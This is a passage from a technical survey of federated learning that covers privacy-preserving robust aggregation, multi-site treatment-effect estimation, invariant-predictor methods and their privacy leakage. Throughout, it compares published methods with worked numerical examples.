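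*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan et al., 2026) divides the work between two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. Clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by a shared random number r that nobody knows. For Krum, the servers calculate squared distances between the encrypted updates and decrypt only the results, which are all r² times too large. This does not change their order, so Krum picks the same update. The servers can also check each other's calculations.

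With 200 clients, two servers and a small model of 100,000 parameters, Krum required 26 GB of communication, the trimmed mean 5.9 GB and FLTrust 0.5 GB. Checking the length of each update required only 0.005 GB. Clipping long updates worked well in the earlier keyboard-scale experiments, so this check may be enough for many large federations.

The masking appears to have a weakness if a server also controls some clients. For the trimmed mean, the servers have access to the differences between clients' values, with each difference multiplied by r. A server with the updates of two clients could use the difference between them to calculate r, and then work out other clients' values for the parameters it handles.

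Trusted hardware could greatly reduce the computation needed to compare updates. A program running in the protected processors that Google uses for its keyboard models could compare individual updates, discard suspicious ones and release only a noisy result. The noise protects the finished model, and comparing encrypted updates does not add it by itself. Clients would have to trust the hardware and the people who check the program, as the keyboard's users already do.

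### Adding noise after aggregation

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise after comparing the updates, without relying on a central server. Participants split their values into secret shares and send the shares to small committees, which together calculate an approximate median. The committees repeatedly count how many values lie below a chosen point, add noise to the count, and use the noisy count to choose the next point. For example, if fewer than half the values lie below zero, the next point is higher.

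Each client changes a count by at most one, so the noise matters little in a large federation. With ten counts for a single parameter and a zCDP budget of 0.1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 7. That is small for counts over 10,000 clients but larger than any count from five hospitals. A real model's privacy budget also has to cover all its parameters, which adds more noise to each count.

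In a simulation with 11,850 clients, 24% of them malicious, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy under one attack. With local noise, accuracy was 16.0% using a newer robust rule called CAF and 10% using the median. All three had a privacy budget (ε) of 100, which is too large to guarantee much privacy. Giskard was the most accurate method in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy budget.

The simulation left out the cryptography, which requires an extremely large amount of communication. With a tenth of participants malicious, the estimated worst-case communication for one participant to calculate the median of a single parameter is 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and nearly 2 TB in a network of a million. The protocol also requires more than three quarters of the participants to be honest.

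### Noise that cancels between clients

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduces CafCor, a much less demanding approach. Each pair of clients uses a shared secret seed to generate noise that cancels in the average, like the masks in secure aggregation. Clients can also add a smaller amount of independent noise that does not cancel.

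The server combines the updates with CAF, a faster alternative to SMEA. CAF finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats. It returns the weighted average from the step with the smallest maximum variance.

The table compares the theoretical error due to privacy for 100 clients, five of them malicious, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

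| | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Trusted server adds the noise, no malicious clients | 1 |
| CafCor | 6 |
| Local noise, no malicious clients | 100 |
| Paired noise with the trimmed mean | 500 |

In experiments of this size, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on images of clothing, matching the accuracy of a trusted server without malicious clients. If the malicious clients gave the server their seeds, accuracy on the digits fell by 8 points. With local noise, accuracy was around 30% or lower. However, ε was 27.8 for the digits and 39.6 for the clothing, so the formal privacy guarantees were very weak.

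CafCor relies on the server following the protocol and on most clients keeping their seeds secret. A client that drops out also leaves noise that no longer cancels.

### Hiding clients in groups

The server can also divide clients into random groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Touat and colleagues describe a system called SHARE that does this. It works like the bucketing method from the last section, except that the server never sees the individual updates in a group.

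Larger groups hide each client better but give malicious clients more influence. Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious. In groups of five, they can spoil at most five of the 20 group averages. In groups of ten, they can spoil five of the ten, and no robust rule can withstand half its inputs being spoiled. Random assignment sometimes puts several malicious clients in the same group, but on average they would still spoil about four of the ten.

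Group averages also reveal more than a single total, and clients must trust the server not to fill a group with fake participants. A federation of four hospitals is too small for this method, because two groups of two would give the server only two averages and no way to tell which one is reliable.

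## Estimating treatment effects across sites without pooling records

A single hospital often has too few patients to estimate a treatment's effect, especially if the outcome is rare. For example, the Antibody Mediated Prevention trials, which tested whether the antibody VRC01 protects people from HIV, enrolled 4,611 people in four regions, of whom 174 were diagnosed with HIV. In *Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate the effect for women in South Africa, who accounted for only 43 of the diagnoses.

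Data from other sites can make such an estimate more precise. But sites have different patients, and their doctors prescribe differently and record different things. *Federated causal inference based on real-world observational data sources*, which concerns Covid vaccine effectiveness, notes that the results of separate studies are hard to compare because the studies also select participants and define variables differently.

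### What each site sends

*Federated Causal Inference* (Khellaf, Bellet and Josse, 2024) compares three ways of estimating an average effect from several randomised trials. The simplest is meta-analysis, in which each site estimates the effect from its own patients and sends the server its estimate and standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error. The server then averages the estimates.

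Alternatively, sites can share summaries of a regression. Each site fits one linear model of the outcome for its treated patients and another for its untreated patients, using characteristics such as age and blood pressure. It sends the coefficients θ̂ₖ of each model and a matrix Mₖ = XₖᵀXₖ, where Xₖ is the table of characteristics with a column of ones added. For each of the two models, the server calculates

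θ̂ = (Σₖ Mₖ)⁻¹ Σₖ Mₖθ̂ₖ

These coefficients are the same as those from a regression on the pooled records. The server sends them to the sites, which use them to predict their patients' outcomes with and without the treatment. Each site sends back the average difference, and the server averages these differences, weighting each site by its number of patients. The formula needs only two sums, so secure aggregation could hide each site's contribution to them.

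Both designs require every site to have enough patients in each treatment group to fit its own regression. If some sites are too small, all the sites can fit the two shared models together over many rounds of federated averaging, then finish the same way.

Khellaf and colleagues tested the designs on the real characteristics of 8,097 brain-injury patients at 13 sites, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The true effect was 0.37. The table gives each design's root mean squared error and how many numbers each site sends when the models use 15 characteristics, as they did here.

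| | Rounds | Numbers each site sends | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, weighted by precision | 1 | 2 | 0.116 |
| Meta-analysis, weighted by number of patients | 1 | 2 | 1.238 |
| Regression summaries | 2 | about 300 | 0.117 |
| Shared models fitted over many rounds | many | 32 per round | 0.073 |
| Pooled records | – | all records | 0.073 |

Weighting by number of patients probably did so badly because some sites had barely enough patients for a regression and produced wildly inaccurate estimates. In theory, the regression summaries should have matched the pooled analysis. They did not, possibly because small sites estimated their own noise levels poorly, which would distort the weights.

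Meta-analysis has an advantage when outcomes differ between sites for reasons unrelated to treatment. Suppose a drug has no effect, but patients at one hospital score 10 points higher on a recovery scale than those at another, whether or not they take it. The hospitals are the same size, and the first gives the drug to 80% of its patients while the second gives it to 20%. In the combined data, treated patients score 6 points higher on average than untreated patients, because most of them come from the first hospital. A meta-analysis avoids this error because each hospital compares only its own patients. Shared models can also avoid it if they include a term for each site.

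### Two sites and two answers

Suppose two sites have the same number of patients. Site A finds that a treatment raises a score by 10 points, with a standard error of 2. Site B finds a rise of 2 points, with a standard error of 1. Precision weighting gives each result a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, here 0.25 and 1:

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 1.25 = 3.6

Weighting by the number of patients gives (10 + 2) / 2 = 6.

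If the treatment has the same effect at both sites, 3.6 is the better estimate, with a standard error of 0.9 compared with 1.1 for the estimate of 6. But if the effect were the same, a difference of 8 points or more would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 studies. It is much more likely that the effects differ. In that case, 6 estimates the average effect on all the patients at the two sites, while 3.6 estimates the average effect in a different population, with four times as many patients like B's as like A's. Khellaf and colleagues therefore warn that precision weighting is biased when the sites study different populations.

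*Federated Causal Inference in Healthcare* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes random-effects meta-analysis, which adds an estimate of the variance between sites to each site's own variance before weighting. With a commonly used estimate of the between-site variance, the combined effect is 5.8. This is an estimate of the average effect across a wider collection of sites from which A and B are a sample. Its standard error is 4.0 because there is little information about the other sites in data from only two.

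For a doctor at site A, the relevant estimate is 10, unless data from B can improve it, so she might not want any of these averages.

### Weighting towards a target population

The two results may differ simply because the sites have different mixes of patients. Suppose the treatment raises the score by 12 points in severe cases and does nothing in mild ones. If five sixths of A's patients are severe cases and one sixth of B's are, the average effect is 10 points at A and 2 points at B.

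Now suppose a third hospital, where a third of patients are severe cases, wants to know what the treatment would do there. Each site can weight its patients to match that hospital:

weight for characteristics x = P(x at the target) / P(x at the site)

At site A, severe cases get a weight of 0.4 and mild ones a weight of 4. At site B, the weights are 2 and 0.8. With these weights, both sites estimate an effect of 4, which is correct for the third hospital. This is the kind of transport described earlier for the kidney-stone data, with the same limits.

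When there are many characteristics, the sites cannot just count how often each combination occurs. Liu and colleagues describe a common solution, which assumes that the weight is an exponential function of the characteristics. The target hospital then needs to share only its averages, such as its patients' mean age and body weight, and each other site calculates its own weights.

### Down-weighting sites that disagree

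Sites may still disagree after this weighting. *Federated Adaptive Causal Estimation (FACE) of Target Treatment Effects* (2021), by the statistician Larry Han and others, protects the target site's estimate by using the data to decide how much weight to give each of the other sites. Liu and colleagues, including Han, extended this approach to outcomes measured as the time until an event. Their method balances the variance of the combined estimate against a penalty proportional to each site's squared disagreement with the target.

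In a simplified version for the two-site example, A is the target and η is the weight on B. The method minimises

4(1 − η)² + η² + c × η × 8²

The first two terms are the variance of the combined estimate, and c sets the strength of the penalty for the 8-point disagreement. With no penalty, B's weight η is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.6. At c = 0.125, η falls to zero and the estimate is 10. If B had found an effect of 9 instead, η would be 0.79 at the same c.

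Ignoring B makes sense if the question is about A's patients and B's differ from them in some unrecorded way. If the question is about everyone at both sites, ignoring B would change the answer from 6 to 10 and hide a real difference between the sites. It would also be a mistake if A's high estimate were a fluke, because B's data could have corrected it. Liu and colleagues add that uncertainty about which sites to include, which the usual confidence intervals ignore, may matter when the sites' estimates differ by about as much as their random errors, particularly when few events have occurred.

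The method was applied to the antibody trials, with women in South Africa as the target population. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the antibody and placebo groups in the proportion who remained free of HIV.

| Day | South African data only | Federated method | Pooled, assuming similar people have the same risk in every region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
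| 330 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 512 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The gain at day 148 is equivalent to having about three times as many participants, but the later gains were small. At day 148 the federated estimate favoured the antibody by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.6). Liu and colleagues tested several dates and measures without correcting for multiple testing, and concluded there was no strong evidence of an overall benefit. They also had access to all the records and used them to calculate the weights towards the target, so the study does not show how well the method works when sites can share only summaries.

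### When a site hardly varies its treatment

Federation can greatly help when a site gives nearly all its patients the same treatment. Suppose one hospital gives a treatment to 99% of its patients of a certain kind and another gives it to 1%. Neither has a good comparison group, but if the hospitals see equal numbers of these patients, half of the patients across both hospitals get the treatment.

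Khellaf, Bellet and Josse (2025), in *Federated Causal Inference from Multi-Site Observational Data via Propensity Score Aggregation*, use this fact to estimate effects from ordinary medical records. Each site fits its own model of how its doctors choose treatments. The sites also train a shared model that predicts which site a patient with given characteristics comes from. The overall probability of treatment is then

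e(x) = Σₖ P(site k | x) eₖ(x)

where eₖ(x) is the probability at site k. In the example, e(x) is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Inverse-probability weighting with the local probabilities would give some patients a weight of 100, but with the overall probability every weight is 2. A doubly robust version adds outcome models that the sites train together.

The researchers tested the doubly robust version on the records of 8,248 trauma patients at 14 French centres, to estimate how tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, affects mortality. Only 638 patients had received the drug, and one centre had given it to just 4 of its 125 patients. A conventional meta-analysis had to leave out centres with too few treated patients, and its result differed from that of an analysis of the pooled records. The federated estimates closely matched the pooled analysis and varied less than those from the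 meta-analysis. Fitting the outcome models took 5,000 rounds.

The method assumes that the site itself does not affect outcomes once the recorded characteristics are taken into account. This assumption matters most when overlap within sites is poor. In the example with 99% and 1%, the analysis mainly compares treated patients at one hospital with untreated patients at the other. If the first hospital's patients score 10 points higher for a reason unrelated to the treatment, a useless treatment will appear to raise the score by 9.8 points. Sites can test the assumption by comparing the outcomes of similar patients who had the same treatment at different hospitals, but in this example there would be few such patients.

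With an external control arm, all the treated patients come from one study and the untreated ones from elsewhere. *FedECA* (2025) gives a federated method for weighting the patients in such a comparison when the outcome is the time until an event.

### A study across five health systems

Studies of the time until an event often use the Cox model, which compares each patient who has the event with everyone still being followed at that moment. In a federation, this comparison group is spread across several hospitals. The model needs only a weighted sum over the group, and each hospital can supply its part. But the sum depends on the coefficients being estimated, so the hospitals would normally have to recalculate their parts many times.

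*Federated target trial emulation for time-to-event outcomes via POLARIS* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repetition. Each site weights its patients by their probability of treatment, calculates its part of the model for a grid of possible coefficients, compresses the results and sends them once. When the researchers divided one health system's data into six sites, the method gave the same estimates as an analysis of the pooled data. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model, which divides the follow-up into periods and assumes a constant event rate within each.

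Wang and colleagues applied their method to five American health systems, including the Mayo Clinic and the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. They compared about 39,000 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with people who had started one of two other kinds of diabetes drug. The GLP-1 group had higher rates of nausea, vomiting and other digestive problems. Men who started GLP-1 drugs had a 25% higher rate of vomiting than men who started SGLT2 inhibitors, one of the alternatives. Among women, the rate was 7% higher. The researchers tested many such subgroups, and several differences disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. The remaining differences were mainly in nausea and vomiting among people with kidney disease, high blood sugar or obesity.

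The patient data show how much recording can differ between sites. At the Pennsylvania hospitals, 60% of people starting a GLP-1 drug had previously used metformin, a very common diabetes drug. At the Mayo Clinic, fewer than ten of 13,518 had. For almost all patients, one network listed no hospital, outpatient or emergency visits in the previous year, although the study required at least one medical encounter. These are almost certainly gaps in the data rather than differences in care, and the affected sites could not properly adjust for what was missing. An analysis of pooled records would have had the same problem.

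*Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects* describes a way to combine sites that record different variables, but a site that never recorded a confounder still cannot adjust for it.

### Hidden confounding

Federation does not remove hidden confounding, and it can make a biased result look more certain. Suppose doctors at every site tend to give a drug to patients who seem likely to recover but do not record that judgement, and this adds 3 points to each site's estimate of the drug's effect. With a standard error of 2 points, a typical site's 95% confidence interval extends almost 4 points either way, so it includes the true effect. Combining 100 such sites reduces the standard error to 0.2 points, so the interval extends only 0.4 points either side of an estimate that is still 3 points too high.

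Methods that down-weight disagreeing sites would not help, because all the sites agree when they share the same bias. If doctors' habits varied from site to site, the bias would vary too, and the sites' estimates would differ. That might alert the researchers to a problem, but the estimates could also differ because the treatment works better at some sites, and the researchers could not tell from the estimates alone which explanation was right.

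## Treating clients as environments to learn invariant predictors

Methods that learn invariant predictors need records from several labelled environments whose data differ. A federation already keeps each client's records separate, so each client can serve as an environment. These methods therefore depend on differences between clients' data, which are usually a problem in federated learning.

The clients have to differ in a relevant way. If hospitals differ only in their death rates, comparing them can't show whether a model relies on the type of scanner.

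### Computing the penalty across clients

The trainable form of invariant risk minimisation, IRMv1, splits neatly between clients. Client k's share of the objective is

Rₖ + λgₖ², where gₖ = dRₖ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1

Here Rₖ is the client's average error, and gₖ measures how much rescaling the predictions would change that error. The client can calculate the gradient of the whole expression from its own records. It sends this gradient to the server, which adds up the clients' gradients and updates the model. The server needs only the sum, so secure aggregation can hide each client's gradient.

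Risk extrapolation takes an extra exchange, because it penalises differences between the clients' errors. The total gradient is a sum in which client k's ordinary gradient has the weight

1 + (2β/m)(Rₖ − R̄)

where R̄ is the average error over the m clients. The clients first send their errors, the server returns the average, and each client then weights its own gradient.

Both calculations assume one local step per round. Longer local training can cancel the penalty. In the earlier example, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and only the strength b of the second effect varies. Suppose b is 1 at one client and 2 at another. With full local training, the first client arrives at X/2 + Z/2 and the second at X/5 + 2Z/5. Each predictor is the best possible for its own client, so rescaling cannot improve it and the penalty is zero. The server averages them to 0.35X + 0.45Z, the same result as without a penalty.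 At a new client with b = −1, this predictor has a mean squared error of 3.5, compared with 1 for X alone. An invariance penalty therefore requires frequent averaging, which loses much of the communication savings of federated averaging.

### An early test on coloured digits

Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021) proposed an early method, CausalFed, in *Towards Causal Federated Learning for Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*. Each client runs its images through a network and sends the resulting features and the labels to the server. The server calculates each client's error and invariance penalty and returns a gradient. A variant replaces the penalty with random matching, which pulls together the features of randomly paired images from different clients.

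In the coloured-digits test, two clients took the place of the two training environments, and the link between colour and label again reversed in the test images. In the other tests, each client's images were rotated by a different angle. The table gives test accuracy.

| | Federated averaging | Invariance penalty | Random matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 11% | 60.3% | 65.6% |
| Rotated digits | 82.7% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
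| Rotated clothing | 72% | 73.9% | 74.6% |

The causal assumption that shape, not colour, determines the label was true because the researchers built the data that way. The large gain also appeared only where a correlation reversed.

Sending features and a label for every record could reveal much more than sending an update. Francis and colleagues acknowledge this concern and describe an alternative in which the server gives every client a small shared dataset covering several environments. Each client applies the penalty across its own data and the shared data, and sends only its updated model. The shared data also gives each client something to compare its own data with during long local training. However, somebody must have suitable data they are free to share.

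### Three recent methods

*Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedDDL, a method designed for photographs. In its causal graph, a photograph's background and the client it comes from both affect the image and the predicted label, although only the object should determine the label. If all of a client's photographs of dogs show them on grass, its model may label a cat on grass as a dog.

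Each client uses a pretrained detector to cut the objects out of its photographs, then pastes them onto blends of backgrounds from those photographs. It trains on both the originals and these composites. Each client also averages the features of its cut-out objects in each class. The server averages these across clients, and training then pulls every client's features towards the shared averages.

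Qi and colleagues tested FedDDL with seven clients on photographs of animals and vehicles against new backgrounds. It was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging. Swapping backgrounds alone produced about half of this gain, and it involves no comparison between clients. The researchers also hid the objects and found that swapping made the model less likely to predict a label from the background. This is evidence that the method works as intended, but they did not test their causal graph against alternatives.

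The method in *FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that two hidden factors produce an image. One, s, covers its meaning, such as an animal's shape, and determines the label. The other, z, covers things like the background. Since no network separates the two perfectly, the graph includes a weak arrow from z to s. Each client splits an image's features into a stable part x_s and a variable part x_z, adds random noise ε to the variable part, and penalises any change in the prediction:

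KL( q(y | x_s, x_z) ‖ q(y | x_s, x_z + αε) )

KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and α sets the amount of noise. The server simply averages the models.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, most of them blurred or otherwise corrupted, average accuracy rose from 53.4% with federated averaging to 86.5%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 68.0% to 94.4%, so most of the gain was not specific to corruption. FedICON, a rival method that adapts models to individual clients, averaged 83.5%. The ten clients differed in their mix of classes, not in corruption, so comparing them could not have shown which features remain predictive when images are blurred.

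The researchers also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which is a better test of learning from differences between clients. They gave each of three clients one style and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.6%, with about 70% of the gain coming from cartoons. Huang and colleagues found that a weak arrow from z to s generally worked better than a full arrow or none. This is a comparison of three network designs, so it does not establish that the arrow exists in the world.

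FedCIFL, from Guo, Yu and colleagues, in *Federated Causally Invariant Feature Learning*, selects named inputs instead of constructing features. It draws no detailed graph, but assumes that the inputs divide into causes C and irrelevant features V such that

P(Y | C, V) = P(Y | C)

and that this relation is the same at every client. To estimate an input's effect, each client weights its records so that those with and without the input are otherwise similar. It then fits a weighted regression and reports which coefficients are close to zero. The server decides by vote how many inputs to drop, drops those with the smallest total effect, and repeats the process until none remain to be dropped.

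The assumption rules out variables that are caused by the target and help predict it. In the small example, Z helps predict Y even when X is known, but its relation to Y varies, so Z fits in neither group. The server also adds up the clients' coefficients without checking that they agree.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on Amazon reviews, training on three types of product and predicting opinions about a fourth. Accuracy averaged 80.1%, compared with 76.4% for the best of eight other selection methods. The main comparison did not include federated averaging on all the inputs, so any gain over it is unknown. The causal interpretation is also doubtful, because a reviewer's opinion causes the words of the review, not the reverse. The method may instead have selected words that are stable signs of an opinion, which would still be useful.

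The results for FedDDL and FedSDWC are less impressive as evidence for invariance when compared with FedIIR. This older method aligns clients' gradients to look for relations that hold across clients, which is closer to the original idea.

| Accuracy | Federated averaging | FedIIR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, first split | 44.4% | 46.4% | 53.4% (FedDDL) |
| Animals, second split | 52.8% | 52.8% | 62.6% (FedDDL) |
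| Vehicles, first split | 63.3% | 63.6% | 73.4% (FedDDL) |
| Vehicles, second split | 59.1% | 56.2% | 66.2% (FedDDL) |
| CIFAR-10, mostly corrupted | 53.4% | 53.9% | 86.5% (FedSDWC) |
| PACS | 71.5% | 71.9% | 82.6% (FedSDWC) |

FedIIR barely improved on federated averaging and did worse on one test. The newer methods' gains probably come more from altering images and features within each client than from learning what stays the same across clients.

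### Whether causal models leak less

Membership inference exploits the gap between a model's errors on training records and its errors on new ones. This gap should be smaller if the model relies on stable relations. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019) formalized this idea in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*. They proved that if the same amount of noise is added to a model that uses only the causal parents of the target and to one that uses all the inputs, the causal model's differential privacy guarantee is at least as strong.

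The theorem requires that the parents are all known and recorded, that their relation to the target never changes, and that there is plenty of data. The training loss must also be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is not true of the loss for ordinary neural networks.

In experiments on simulated data with known graphs, the causal models' advantage depended on where the non-members came from. If they came from the same distribution as the training records, attacks on large training sets were about as accurate as guessing for both kinds of model. If they came from a very different distribution, attacks were up to 80% accurate against neural networks but stayed near 50% against causal models. The attacker may then have been partly telling two populations apart, which wouldn't help identify which of one hospital's patients were in the training data. The causal models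 were also much simpler than the networks, which may explain some of the difference.

Mistakes in the graph weakened the protection. On one dataset, attack accuracy rose from 50% with the two true parents as inputs to 61% after Tople and colleagues added two false ones. It was 76% for the neural network.

Later tests gave mixed results. Francis and colleagues reported that CausalFed's invariance penalty reduced attack accuracy on the coloured digits from 79% to 57%. But this attack does not measure what the server could learn from the features and labels clients send it.

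*The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021), a follow-up to the theorem with two of the same authors, found that higher accuracy in new environments did not reliably mean less leakage. On rotated images, random matching was more accurate than invariant risk minimisation but leaked more. Models leaked less when they had learned stable features, such as an object's shape, better. Random matching had learned them poorly, so its success in CausalFed is weak evidence of causal learning. On chest X-rays, Mahajan and colleagues could not draw a conclusion because they had no way to measure stable features.

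A federation may also want to hide whether a particular hospital took part. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, simulated four parties whose data contained a cause of the target and an effect of it. The noise in the effect differed between parties. An attacker had more trouble detecting whether one party had taken part when the model used only the cause, or had been trained with invariant risk minimisation, than when it was trained normally. Even the causal model leaked a little information about who took part, because leaving out a party reduces the training data and makes the model's estimates less precise.

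*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) reports the least encouraging results, using a stronger attack on more realistic data. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Of the groups that broke this pattern, the most exposed was about ten times as vulnerable to the attack as birds that fitted it. Training methods designed to reduce reliance on the background did not consistently improve privacy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since a model can become more accurate on unusual cases in general and still memorise the ones it trained on. These methods do not start from known causal parents, so the results do not contradict the theorem. But a federation would rarely know the parents either, so it would still need the noise of differential privacy.

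### When the most informative client looks like an attacker

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of unusual updates, but an unusual client's data may be the only evidence that a relation is unstable. The following examples are inferred from how the methods work, not from experimental results.

Suppose b is 1 at four hospitals and −1 at a fifth, and the shared model is X/2 + Z/2. This is the best possible predictor at the first four hospitals, so their gradients are zero, with or without an IRMv1 penalty. The fifth hospital's ordinary gradient is −2 for the weight on X and 6 for the weight on Z, so a step based on it would increase the weight on X and decrease the weight on Z. The coordinate median and the trimmed mean ignore this gradient, and Krum picks one of the zeros. The model therefore doesn't change, and its error remains 0.5 at four hospitals and 3.5 at the fifth, whereas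 plain averaging would have reduced its reliance on Z.

Without a robust rule, one client with corrupted data can make a true cause look unstable. Suppose ten clients have X as their only input, and Y = X + noise of variance 1, but one client reverses the sign of its outcomes, perhaps through a coding mistake. Ordinary training on all ten gives X a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, and the error at the other nine rises only from 1 to 1.04. But IRMv1's penalty can be zero at all ten only if the weight is zero, so a very heavy penalty produces a model that always predicts zero, with an error of 2 at the other nine. Given enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject X as a cause.

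The server could accept any relation that holds at nine clients out of ten. This rule would keep X in the second example, but it would also keep an unstable input whose instability showed up at only one honest hospital. In both cases one client disagrees with the rest, and determining whether that client is wrong or informative requires outside knowledge, such as an audit of how it recorded its outcomes.

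### Whether the gains would survive a stronger baseline

The gain on the coloured digits would probably remain, because tuning ordinary training on clients where colour is useful would not teach the model to ignore colour. The other results are less certain, given how well ordinary training did against specialised methods when the data were pooled.

FedDDL also benefited from a pretrained detector that located the object in each training photograph. A fairer comparison would train federated averaging on the same composites, or start both methods from the same pretrained network. FedSDWC altered its training images before they were passed to its causal model, so federated averaging should be trained on those altered images too. FedCIFL should be compared with a well-tuned model that uses every input.

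Federations suit such a test because they can hold out entire clients. Researchers could train on some hospitals, choose each method's settings on a second group and report accuracy on a third. If an invariant method was more accurate on the third group, the improvement would be hard to attribute to weak tuning of the other methods.
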